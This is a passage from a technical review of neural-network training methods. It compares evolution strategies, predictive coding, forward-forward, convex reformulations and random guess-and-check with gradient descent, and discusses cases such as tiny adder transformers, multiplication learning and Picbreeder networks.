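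How EGGROLL compares with GRPO also depends on the architecture. Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned RWKV, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on Countdown with one GPU. In the same time, EGGROLL reached 35% and GRPO 23%. RWKV is a recurrent network that needs little memory per answer, so EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers in parallel, while GRPO could generate only 64. On Qwen transformers, the two methods performed similarly.

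### Drift and forgetting

The irrelevant movement can damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Abdi and colleagues trained the Qwen model on Countdown and measured its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy stopped improving much after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, eventually by about 10% from its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 updates, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

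Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain the distance as a random walk. If the reward doesn't depend on most directions, the expected squared distance after T updates is

α²Td/N

After 100 updates to a model with 4 billion weights, with α = 0.00075 and N = 30, the formula for random movement gives a distance of 86.6, and the measured distance was 87.3. After three more tasks of 100 updates each, the formula gives 173.2, and the measured distance was 173.0. Nearly all the movement was therefore random. GRPO moved the weights only 1.8 over the same four tasks.

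In this experiment, evolution strategies lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. But on a test of following instructions, evolution strategies raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3, so the drift doesn't harm every ability equally. The model also lost much more of what it had learned on earlier tasks when it was trained for 300 updates per task instead of 100.

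*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that this drift and the poor alignment make direct evolution strategies "ineffective and unstable" for large language models. The fine-tuning results contradict the claim that they are ineffective, but the drift does occur. By the random-walk formula, using a hundred times as many copies would reduce the drift tenfold but require a hundred times the computation per update. Stopping early limits the drift with less computation.

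### Predictive coding

Some alternatives to backpropagation come from attempts to explain how brains learn. Backpropagation seems biologically implausible because it needs a separate backward pass that carries exact error signals through every layer. In predictive coding, each weight's update depends only on information available at the neurons it connects.

Each layer predicts the activity of the next one, and the network's energy is half the sum of the squared prediction errors. For each training example, the hidden activities first settle to values that minimise the energy, with the input and correct output held fixed. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error at its output multiplied by the activity at its input.

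*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) calls this order of events prospective configuration, because the activities move towards their future values before the weights change. Its example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear's ear is damaged, so it hears no water but still smells the salmon. Learning not to expect the sound shouldn't make the bear stop expecting the smell.

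Suppose the river is an input of 1, which feeds a hidden unit z through weight w. The unit predicts sound az and smell bz, and all three weights start at 1. The correct values are now 0 for sound and 1 for smell. Backpropagation lowers a and w but leaves b unchanged, so the smell prediction falls too. Predictive coding first minimises

½(z − w)² + ½(0 − az)² + ½(1 − bz)²

over z, which gives z = ⅔. At this value the smell prediction is too low, so the second stage raises b while lowering a and w. With learning rates that bring the sound prediction down to 0.64 in one step, the smell prediction falls to 0.80 under backpropagation but only to 0.92 under predictive coding.

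Song and colleagues found advantages of this kind in small networks, for example when training on one example at a time or on a sequence of tasks. The largest-scale results that clearly match backpropagation appear to be on small images. Pinchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*, got comparable accuracy with convolutional networks of five to seven layers on datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, but accuracy fell behind in deeper networks. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, trained residual networks with up to 128 layers, but on simple classification tasks. Settling the activities also takes many iterations per example on ordinary hardware, so the method is slower even where it is as accurate.

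### The forward-forward algorithm

Geoffrey Hinton's *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses real data, such as an image with its correct label written into some of the pixels, and the other uses false data, such as an image with a wrong label. Each layer adjusts its own weights to make the sum of its squared activities high for real data and low for false data. The network rescales each layer's activities to a fixed length before passing them on, so that the next layer can't just copy the previous layer's answer. To classify a new image, the network tries every label and picks the one that gives the highest total of squared activities.

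Hinton got a test error of 1.36% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. This was about the same as backpropagation on a similar network, but it took roughly three times as many passes over the data. The error on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, was 41% to 46%, compared with 37% to 39% for backpropagation. Later variants do better on photographs, but MNIST remains the largest task on which the original method has clearly matched backpropagation.

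### Convex reformulations

For one type of network, it is possible to find the best weights without following the network's loss downhill at all. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, studied networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units:

f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ max(0, uⱼ·x)

A ReLU unit is linear on the examples where it is active and zero on the rest. Let X be the matrix of n training inputs, and let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each example on which the unit is active and 0 for the others. The unit's contribution to the outputs is then DXv, where v = αu is its input weight vector u multiplied by its output weight α. This is linear in v, so the only difficulty is not knowing in advance which examples each unit should be active on.

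A finite dataset allows only a finite number of activation patterns, so Pilanci and Ergen include all of them:

minimise ½‖Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ − v′ᵢ) − y‖² + β Σᵢ(‖vᵢ‖ + ‖v′ᵢ‖)

The vectors vᵢ and v′ᵢ represent units with positive and negative output weights, and linear constraints make them consistent with pattern Dᵢ. The second term is equivalent to a penalty on the squared size of the original weights. The problem is convex, so standard solvers find its global minimum. This minimum gives the best weights for the original network if that network has enough hidden units, with at most n + 1 needed. This doesn't conflict with Blum and Rivest's hardness result, which concerned a network with only two hidden units.

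Knowing the optimum makes it possible to check whether ordinary training reaches it. In small examples, Pilanci and Ergen found that SGD on narrow networks sometimes stopped at a worse solution, while wide networks reached the optimum. A simple case shows why. There are two training points, x = −1 and x = 1, both with target 1, and every output weight is fixed at 1. A hidden unit with a positive weight responds only to x = 1, and one with a negative weight only to x = −1. If all the hidden weights start small with the same sign, every unit responds to the same point, and gradient descent never fits the other. With random signs, this happens on average in half of runs with two units but only one in 512 with ten. Such examples suggest that adding units can often prevent gradient descent from failing to fit the training data, but they don't establish this for deep networks.

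The method doesn't scale because the number of patterns grows too fast. For 100 examples in general position, there are 200 patterns with two inputs and about 3.8 trillion with ten. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each described by 3,072 numbers, the count has about 5,000 digits. Solvers can sample some of the patterns instead, but they are then not guaranteed to find the global optimum.

### Where gradient-free training has an advantage

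Evolution strategies are most useful when the quantity of interest has no usable gradient. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used them to train models to judge their own knowledge. The score depends on how a model's answer to a question relates to its separate statement about whether it knows the answer, so ordinary training on individual examples is awkward. Metz and colleagues also used evolution strategies to train the learned optimizer VeLO.

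Evolution strategies also work directly with low-precision weights, because they only have to run the network in the format that people will use. Backpropagation needs special care with such formats. Sarkar and colleagues converted a 7-billion-weight model to 8-bit integers, which left it unable to solve any of the school mathematics problems. They then used EGGROLL to recover part of this ability.

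Running only forward passes saves memory, because intermediate results don't have to be stored for a backward pass. *DART-ES* (2026), a variant that gives more weight to problems of useful difficulty, used 21% to 51% less peak memory per GPU than GRPO, and its steps were 15% to 50% faster. Its average accuracy on GSM8K across five models was 73.5%, compared with 73.3% for GRPO.

Finally, the copies can run on separate machines that exchange only random seeds and scores, because each machine can recreate another's noise from its seed. For 30 copies, that is a few hundred bytes per update, whereas a full gradient for 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. This makes it easy to use many loosely connected machines, although the total computation still grows with the number of copies.

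## Solutions that exist but training does not find

A training run can fail because no weights of that network solve the task, or because training didn't find them. A working set of weights rules out the first explanation. Researchers have ruled it out for multiplication and for a network that draws a skull. In both cases, gradient descent succeeded once they changed something other than the optimizer. A contest for tiny networks that add numbers also shows a gap between designed and trained weights, but the comparison is less direct.

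### The smallest network that can add

In AdderBoard, a contest run by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, entrants try to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. The network has to write the sum one digit at a time and get at least 99% of about 10,000 test problems right. Entrants set the weights by hand in one category and must use a general-purpose training algorithm to find them in the other.

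*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a smaller trained model that the April 2026 leaderboard left out. Six months later, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported that an AI agent had designed an adder smaller than the best hand-set one, for about $4 in model usage.

| Weights | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | First entries, by two coding agents | 6,080 and 1,644 |
| Trained | Best on the April leaderboard | 62 |
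| Trained | Zarechnev | 57 |
| Designed | Best on the April leaderboard | 10 |
| Designed | Ganesan's agent | 5 |

A few numbers are enough because addition repeats one simple operation. Suppose attention has already brought together two digits and the incoming carry, and their total is s. The outgoing carry is

max(0, s − 9) − max(0, s − 10)

which is 0 for totals up to 9 and 1 from 10 upwards. Subtracting ten times the carry leaves the digit t to write. The network can then give each candidate digit k the score 2kt − k², which is highest at k = t, so one formula replaces ten separate sets of output weights. Several hand-set entries use versions of these tricks. A 36-parameter version of *TinyAdder* also makes attention fall tenfold with each position, which builds place value into the network.

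Entrants who design weights this way already know how addition works. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* reports a guess, made before the work started, that 100 parameters would probably be enough. Training, by contrast, starts from random weights and has to discover place value and carrying from examples.

### How the trained models shrank

Zarechnev started from another entrant's 242-parameter model and shrank it in twelve steps. He looked for regularities in the trained weights and built them into the next architecture. For example, representing each of the ten digits by two free numbers takes 20 parameters, but placing the digits at equal intervals along a circle takes three, for the radius, the starting angle and the spacing. In the last step, he used one ten-parameter matrix for three purposes. Some restrictions failed in larger models but worked in smaller ones,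 so he had to keep retesting them.

The training data mattered as much as the architecture. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, the carry passes through every digit, but this happens in only about one in 2 billion random problems. In early runs, Zarechnev therefore included extra problems with many carries and removed them once the network got 90% of digits right. Accuracy then fell, the extra problems were added again, and the cycle repeated. Only about one in ten random starts succeeded with a 75-parameter model.

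Zarechnev then raised the share of carry-heavy problems from 30% to 80% and phased them out on a fixed schedule, regardless of accuracy. With a 74-parameter model, all three random starts succeeded. He describes this as raising the success rate from about 10% to 100%. If the rate were still 10%, three successes in a row would happen one time in 1,000, so the improvement is almost certainly real. But the true rate may be well below 100%, since even a 50% rate would produce the same result one time in eight.

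These runs are better evidence about training than the gap between the two records. The successful runs show that the 75-parameter network can add, but gradient descent failed to find the solution from most starting points. Changing the data fixed this with almost the same network.

### What the gap between the records measures

Zarechnev compares his model with hand-set ones of 36 to 40 parameters, and says his needs more because SGD has to find the solution rather than start from it. His model is 1.4 times as large as a 40-parameter one and 5.7 times as large as the ten-parameter record. Neither ratio isolates the effect of training, because the architectures differ. A clean test would train the ten-parameter architecture from many random starts.

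The counting rules are also generous. AdderBoard counts a number once however many times the network uses it, and leaves out fixed position encodings. *TinyAdder* describes a nine-parameter version as "pushing the rules", because it expands nine numbers into much larger weight matrices. Ganesan lists the previous record as a disputed six parameters, or ten under strict counting. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets stricter rules for a rival contest, which also counts frozen parameters and most stored tables. Zarechnev's total of 57 leaves out ten values that he fixed in advance.

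Failed training does not prove that a smaller network cannot do a task. When Zarechnev cut the hidden layer from two units to one, the network got only 60% of digits right. He concludes that detecting carries requires two units, but a solution with one may exist that training did not find.

### Multiplication

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind OPAL) comes closer to a clean test. Its two-layer transformer, trained in the ordinary way on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, got only about 1% of answers fully right. Accuracy was just as low on the training data, so the network had failed even to fit the examples. A 12-layer network did no better.

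The same two-layer network reached 100% accuracy on new problems when its training examples initially included written-out intermediate steps. The team removed these steps a few tokens at a time, until the examples contained only the two numbers and the answer. The network therefore has weights that solve the task, but ordinary training did not find them.

To see what the failed network lacked, number the digits of the two factors from the right as a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. Column k of the long multiplication has the running total

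ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ + carry from column k − 1

where the sum covers every pair with i + j = k. The last digit of ĉₖ goes into the answer, and the rest carries over. For 12 × 34, the running totals are 8, 10 and 4, which give 408. With four-digit numbers, a middle column combines up to four products with a carry that depends on all the columns before it.

The failed network soon learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one. It learned the third from the right later, but never the other four. Those four digits came to account for almost all the remaining loss and gradient, yet their loss stopped falling. Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and found that the middle output digits didn't respond properly to the earlier inputs they depend on. In the successful network, the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, where the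 second layer could retrieve them.

The team then trained a new network without any written working, but with an extra term in the loss:

loss = next-token loss + λ × squared error in predicting ĉₖ

Linear readouts from two attention heads made the predictions, and λ set the weight of the extra term. This network got 99% of answers right.

The fix keeps the same update rule but adds a term to the objective that trains the network to compute a particular intermediate result. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this term only helps with multiplication. An optimizer that found the same solution from the answers alone would expand what training can find, and no theorem like the one for parity rules this out. The study didn't search for such an optimizer. It ran ordinary training at the learning rate of the successful method, and other settings might have worked better. Bai and colleagues also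 cite an earlier experiment in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion weights reached 95%, so ordinary training doesn't always fail this badly.

Changing how the numbers are written may also remove the difficulty. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that distant digits have to interact only because transformers read numbers as a single line of text. Arranging the digit products in a two-dimensional grid makes each step local, and 321 parameters are then enough for multiplication.

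### Networks that people bred

Training can also find a solution that works but is badly organised inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from 15 at a time, and the software then randomly changed the networks behind those pictures, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Visitors had no fixed target, and they arrived at thousands of pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

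The team rewrote each of these three networks as an ordinary layered network that draws exactly the same picture. They then reset the weights to random values and trained the network with SGD to reproduce the picture. The trained copies draw almost the same pictures as the originals, but their hidden neurons behave very differently. Each neuron's activity across all pixels can be displayed as a picture. In the evolved skull network, these pictures show left–right symmetry from the early layers onward, whereas in the trained network they show irregular patches that combine into a symmetrical skull only at the output.

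Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved networks, changing a single weight can open the skull's mouth, close one eye or swing the apple's stem. In the trained skull network, it produces meaningless distortions. They call the trained structure fractured, because the network computes one thing separately in several places, and entangled, because unrelated features depend on the same weights. The difference remained when they varied random combinations of weights. Networks with only ReLU units were also disorganised.

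These tests don't produce a single score. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proposed one, the share of nonzero weights that researchers can perturb while an AI model still recognises the object in the picture.

Since the two skull networks give nearly the same colour at every pixel, neither is better at drawing the skull. Their internal differences matter only if someone changes the networks further. Kumar and colleagues argue that fractured networks will be worse at learning new things, since a network that represents symmetry once can reuse it for another face. This is plausible, but they only looked at what happens when the weights are varied, and didn't test which network learns a second picture faster.

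An appendix gives more direct evidence about whether SGD can reach a solution that exists. SGD got stuck in all three attempts to train the original evolved architecture, before its conversion to layers, even though weights that draw the skull perfectly were known to exist for it. SGD had no trouble fitting the picture with the layered version, which has many more connections. This matches the earlier examples in which extra units kept gradient descent from getting stuck, although it is only one unusual network with three random starts.

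### Is gradient descent to blame?

The disorder may come from aiming at a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment that used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce existing pictures without human selection. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that a similar problem can arise without gradients. The comparison also favours the evolved networks, because every target picture came from a network already known to be orderly.

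*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the Picbreeder process with AI models choosing the pictures. One resulting skull network was less fractured than the SGD-trained one, but it didn't separate features such as the eyes and mouth. Evolution could also change the network's architecture, whereas SGD trained a fixed one.

Gradient descent found more orderly solutions when Do and colleagues repeatedly removed neurons that behaved almost like others in the same layer, then continued training. The resulting networks scored above zero on all three pictures, while networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero. The score peaked at a particular depth for each picture and was higher with Muon than with Adam.

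In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the loss instead. They trained a second network to compress the hidden activity of the first, and trained the first both to do its task and to make that activity easy to compress. On the butterfly, this produced more symmetrical neurons, though not from every random start.

They also tested the method on division modulo 97, where a small transformer memorises its training examples long before it can solve new ones. With weight decay alone, the median run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. Adding the best version of the compression loss cut this to 8,000. This twelvefold reduction in steps leaves out the second network's computation, and the team didn't tune the baseline's weight decay for speed. In some versions, even a second network with fixed random weights made training two to three times faster.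 As with multiplication, the improvement came from a new objective, and the team still trained with gradient descent.

It is also unclear how far results from a few small image networks apply to large models. Each network is trained on every pixel of a single picture, so it never has to learn a rule that works on unseen cases. A language model is trained on many examples of the same rule, which may push it towards one shared mechanism. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest testing it by training a network on many different skulls.

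The paper's evidence from large models is mostly inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but that doesn't show whether it had learned one general method or had seen more examples. The skull comparison was possible because an orderly network with the same output already existed, and nobody has a comparable network for a large language model.

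## Random search as a test of what gradient descent contributes

Weights drawn at random from all those that fit the training data usually give a network that does much better than chance on new data. Much of the ability to generalise therefore comes from the architecture rather than from gradient descent. In most direct comparisons, gradient descent still finds better weights than random selection, but these tests cover only small networks and datasets.

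### Good solutions could simply be more common

In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the images in CIFAR-10 random labels and found that SGD could still train a network to fit all of them. No rule connects a random label to its image, so the network had to memorise the examples. Such a network could also memorise correctly labelled images and do no better than chance on new ones, but networks trained on the correct labels recognise new images well.

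One explanation for why trained networks generalise is that gradient descent is biased towards functions that do. Another is that most weight settings that fit the training data produce such functions, so almost any method that fits the data would find one. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) argues for the second explanation, which it calls the volume hypothesis.

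The volumes of minima can differ enormously when a network has many weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a minimum twice as wide along each of N weights has 2ᴺ times the volume. With 10,000 weights, a minimum 1% wider along each one has about 10⁴³ times the volume. When researchers used wrong labels to steer training towards solutions that generalise very badly, those solutions had much smaller volumes than ordinary ones.

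Simple functions probably take up more of the weight space because they leave more weights free. Suppose a network has ten hidden ReLU units, each with two input weights and one output weight, and every weight is −1, 0 or 1. If one unit is enough to compute a function, the other nine can have an output weight of 0 and any input weights. That gives 9⁹, or about 387 million, settings that compute the same function. A function that needs all ten units leaves none of them free to vary in this way. If the data follow a simple rule, random selection will therefore tend to favour it.

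### Guess and check

The most direct test of the volume hypothesis is guess and check, which draws complete sets of weights at random until one classifies every training example correctly. Only the distribution it draws from makes it more likely to find some fitting weights than others.

Random search is limited by the number of guesses it needs. A function that labels examples by coin flips gets all n two-way labels right with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Ten labels take about a thousand guesses, 32 take about 4 billion, and 100 take about 1.3 × 10³⁰, or 40 trillion years at a billion guesses per second. With ten categories, 30 labels take about 10³⁰ guesses. Real networks don't label examples by coin flips, so the actual number can be higher or lower, but it still grows exponentially. The main experiments stopped at 32 examples.

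Guess and check could in theory generalise well on datasets far too large for anyone to run it. Suppose a random draw computes the correct function with probability p. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). Among the draws that fit, the expected share with an error above ε is therefore at most

exp(−εn)/p

Suppose randomly chosen weights have a 10⁻³⁰ chance of giving a network that makes no errors. If we draw weights at random until a network fits about 740 training examples, the chance that its error rate on new examples exceeds 10% is below 1%, though finding that network could take 10³⁰ guesses. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) traces this kind of argument to two papers from 2024.

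The argument is only useful if p is not too small. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved a result of this type for ReLU networks with continuous weights. They assume that a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, and they draw uniformly from all the weight settings with which a larger network, of width W and depth D, fits the training data. The number of examples needed to generalise is then proportional to wdWD, ignoring logarithms. The larger network has about W²D weights, so when w and d are small, the number of examples needed grows much more slowly with W than the number of weights does. A weaker guarantee holds if some of the labels are wrong. The theorem shows that random selection can generalise, but doesn't compare it with gradient descent.

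### The claim that gradient descent adds little

The idea came from the observation that very different training methods all generalise. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports training one image classifier with eleven gradient methods and two others. All thirteen generalised far better than a linear model.

Chiang and colleagues removed the optimizer altogether. They used guess and check to train LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, on 2 to 32 images from pairs of categories in MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each guess, they drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. LeNet can fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images. But the networks they found by guessing did about as well on the test images as those trained by SGD.

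That result depends on comparing only networks with similar training losses, adjusted for the size of the weights. *Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides for a talk on the study, acknowledges that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most of the guessed networks had higher losses. Comparing networks at equal loss is a fair way to study the loss landscape, but it leaves out any benefit SGD gets from reaching lower losses.

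Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, had reached a similar conclusion with 10,000 training images by estimating the results of random selection instead of running it. Their network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned to tell even digits from odd ones. They trained it a million times from different starting weights and recorded how each trained copy labelled the same 100 test images.

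The random sample consisted of a million functions drawn from a Gaussian process conditioned on the training data. Before conditioning, the process describes the functions that infinitely wide networks with random weights compute. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, yet 913 of them appeared in both the SGD runs and the random draws, making up 97.7% of the runs and 99.96% of the draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random selection. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had found similar agreement for small logical functions.

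The agreement was weaker when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, with an average error of 13.4% for trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Training settings also mattered. With Adam and a different loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and then quadrupling the learning rate lowered it to 2.14%.

Mingard and colleagues distinguish why networks generalise at all from how tuning makes them generalise better. They attribute the first mainly to the architecture. But halving the error is a large improvement for anyone using the network, so their results leave plenty of room for a better optimizer. The Gaussian process also only approximates networks of finite width.

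### The effect of the starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that Chiang and colleagues had put SGD at a disadvantage by starting it from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the same distribution they used for guessing. Such large weights produce large outputs. With the usual loss for two categories, an example's gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the correct category's output minus the other's. This factor is 0.27 at m = 1 but 2 × 10⁻⁹ at m = 20, so SGD almost stopped once it had classified every training image correctly.

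Guess and check doesn't have this problem. Multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not which one is larger, so it doesn't change the network's answers.

Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

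They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but their loss was above zero, so SGD could still change them. Test accuracy improved in almost every case. Weights that generalise this well must therefore occupy only a small part of the region of weights that fit the training data, and SGD finds them consistently. Peleg and Hein link SGD's advantage to larger margins, meaning that the training examples lie further from the boundary between the categories.

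### Width and depth

To separate the effects of SGD from those of the architecture, Peleg and Hein varied the width and depth of three kinds of network. Making the networks wider improved test accuracy with SGD but had little effect with guess and check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Making the networks deeper lowered accuracy with guess and check, and either lowered it or left it unchanged with SGD. They attribute this to the architecture and don't claim that depth also hurts with more data.

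The width result raises the possibility of a better optimizer for narrow networks. The narrowest network generalized well when trained on 400 images, so good weights exist for it, but SGD doesn't find them with a few dozen images. This doesn't prove that another method could find them from the smaller set, because more images give more information about the right answer. But wide networks do better than narrow ones on the same few images, which suggests that SGD doesn't make full use of the data in a narrow network.

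Theorists found a different pattern in 2025 for matrix factorisation, which fills in the missing entries of a matrix by writing it as a product of several weight matrices. They proved that guess and check generalises worse as the weight matrices get wider, and that it is inferior to gradient descent in this case. But it generalises better as the number of matrices grows.

For example, suppose the known entries are [[1, 2], [3, ?]] and the true matrix has rank one, meaning that its rows are multiples of each other, so the missing entry is 6. If the matrix is a product of two very wide random matrices, each entry is a sum of many independent terms, and the four entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers. Knowing three of them doesn't help predict the fourth, so guess and check can't fill it in.

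A product of many small random matrices behaves differently, because one direction dominates. With two-by-two Gaussian matrices, each added factor typically halves the smaller singular value relative to the larger one. After ten factors the product is close to rank one, and most weights that fit the three known entries give a fourth entry close to 6. The same random selection can therefore be useless or nearly perfect at predicting the missing entry, depending on the architecture.

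### Counting solutions on larger datasets

Guess and check can't handle hundreds of images, but a technique from statistical physics can estimate what it would find. The Wang–Landau algorithm takes a random walk through the weights and keeps an estimate g(A, Q) of how many settings have training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. It accepts a move to new accuracies A′ and Q′ with probability

min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′))

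and then raises the estimate for wherever it is. The walk therefore avoids common combinations and seeks out rare ones, including perfect training accuracy. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates give their relative volumes. The test accuracy with the largest volume at perfect training accuracy is the one that guess and check would most likely produce.

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used versions of this algorithm on networks with up to a million weights, for tasks that included predicting house prices and the properties of polymers and recognizing handwritten digits. At the same training loss, typical weights did as well as or better than those SGD found. The advantage shrank as networks became wider, and on one regression task it disappeared at a width of 1,000. They suggest developing optimizers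 that find typical weights, which would improve on gradient descent in narrow networks.

This seems to contradict Peleg and Hein, who found that SGD did better. Pakman and colleagues suggested that the amount of data explains the difference, and tested this with 30, 300 and 600 training images. They used three small convolutional networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, with each weight restricted to −1 or +1. For gradient training, they used Adam to adjust ordinary weights, and the network used only the signs of those weights. The table gives test accuracy for the smallest network with full-batch training. I calculated the last column by dividing the error of random selection by that of gradient training.

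| Dataset | Training images | Random selection | Gradient training | Gap (percentage points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

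Gradient training's lead over random search shrank between 30 and 300 images for every network on both datasets. Between 300 and 600 images, it shrank in five of six cases with full batches, but in only three of six with small batches. At 600 images, gradient training was still ahead by 5.4 to 13.5 points.

Whether gradient descent's advantage diminishes with more data depends on how one measures it. The gap in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. The ratio of random selection's error rate to gradient descent's also falls on Fashion-MNIST, but it rises on MNIST. In all six cases, random selection with 600 images did worse than full-batch gradient training with 300.

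I doubt that data size fully explains the conflict between the earlier studies. In Yang and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, typical weights generally outperformed SGD with 250 training images. Pakman and colleagues used a similar number, 300, and found that SGD did better by 16.6 points. But Yang and colleagues' network had only 362 weights, about 200 times fewer than Pakman and colleagues' network. Network size therefore probably matters as well, which fits Peleg and Hein's finding that extra width helps SGD but not random selection. The restriction to weights of −1 and +1 could also play a part.

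The effects of width and depth on random selection are also unsettled. Pakman and colleagues found that greater width usually improved random selection a little, while Peleg and Hein found almost no effect. The matrix factorisation theorem predicts that greater width makes random selection worse. Extra depth had mixed effects.

### Training without batch noise

The advantage of gradient descent could come from the gradients themselves or the noise from small random batches. Many researchers believed this noise was essential because it moved training away from solutions that generalise badly.

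In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) removed the noise of sampling small batches by training a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 training images in every batch. It reached 95.68% validation accuracy, comparable to a strong SGD baseline. The training images were still randomly altered, for example by shifting them. Without these alterations, the gradients had no randomness, and accuracy was still above 95%.

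Simply enlarging the batch was not enough, since full-batch training with default settings fitted the training data poorly and generalised poorly. The team used more steps, limited the size of the gradients and added a term to the loss. The term comes from earlier theory, in which SGD with learning rate η behaves approximately like gradient descent on

L(w) + (η/4) × average of ‖g_B‖²

where g_B is the gradient on one batch. Suppose there are two batches, with gradients 3 and −3 for the only weight. The full gradient is zero, so plain gradient descent stops. But the average squared gradient is 9, so the extra term still favours moving to a point where both batch gradients are small. Adding the term explicitly can therefore supply a preference that SGD gets from its noise.

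Noise thus influences which solution SGD finds, but an explicit penalty can replace it. Consistent with this, Pakman and colleagues found that full-batch training had higher average accuracy than small-batch training in 16 of 18 comparisons, although they didn't tune the learning rate separately for each. Small batches are still far more efficient, as Geiping and colleagues acknowledge.

### How much each part contributes

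The results of Pakman and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much of a network's accuracy on new images comes from gradient descent. A function drawn uniformly from all functions that fit the training images would get 10% of new images right, because there are ten categories. On MNIST with 30 training images, the smallest network scored 18.5 percentage points above this with random weights and 48.7 points above it with gradient training. The architecture and the distribution of random weights therefore account for 38% of the improvement over chance. Their share is 83% with 600 training images, and 71% in Peleg and Hein's test with 16 images and two categories.

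The rest comes from the gradient method's tendency to find some of the weights that fit the data more often than others. In these networks, a new training method that fitted the data without any such tendency would generalise worse than gradient descent, however fast it was. In Yang and colleagues' narrow networks, it would generalise as well as gradient descent or better.

Nobody has made this comparison for a large language model. Pakman and colleagues' longest run took 645 hours for a network with 152,000 weights and 600 training images. When a model sees most of its training text only once and never fits it perfectly, the relevant comparison would instead be with typical weights that have the same training loss. Nobody has a practical way to sample those for a network with billions of weights.

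## How the choice of optimizer changes the function learned

When many functions fit the training data, the optimizer helps determine which one training finds. For simple models, theorems identify which function each optimizer tends to find. Experiments confirm that a neural network trained with different optimizers can reach the same loss but learn different functions. There is much less evidence that any one optimizer consistently finds more useful functions.

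### The nearest fit

The example with two weights had one training point, x = (1, 2) with target 5, and every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it exactly. Each gradient is the error times (1, 2), so gradient descent can only add multiples of (1, 2) to its starting weights. From (0, 0), the only exact fit it can reach is the weights (1, 2).

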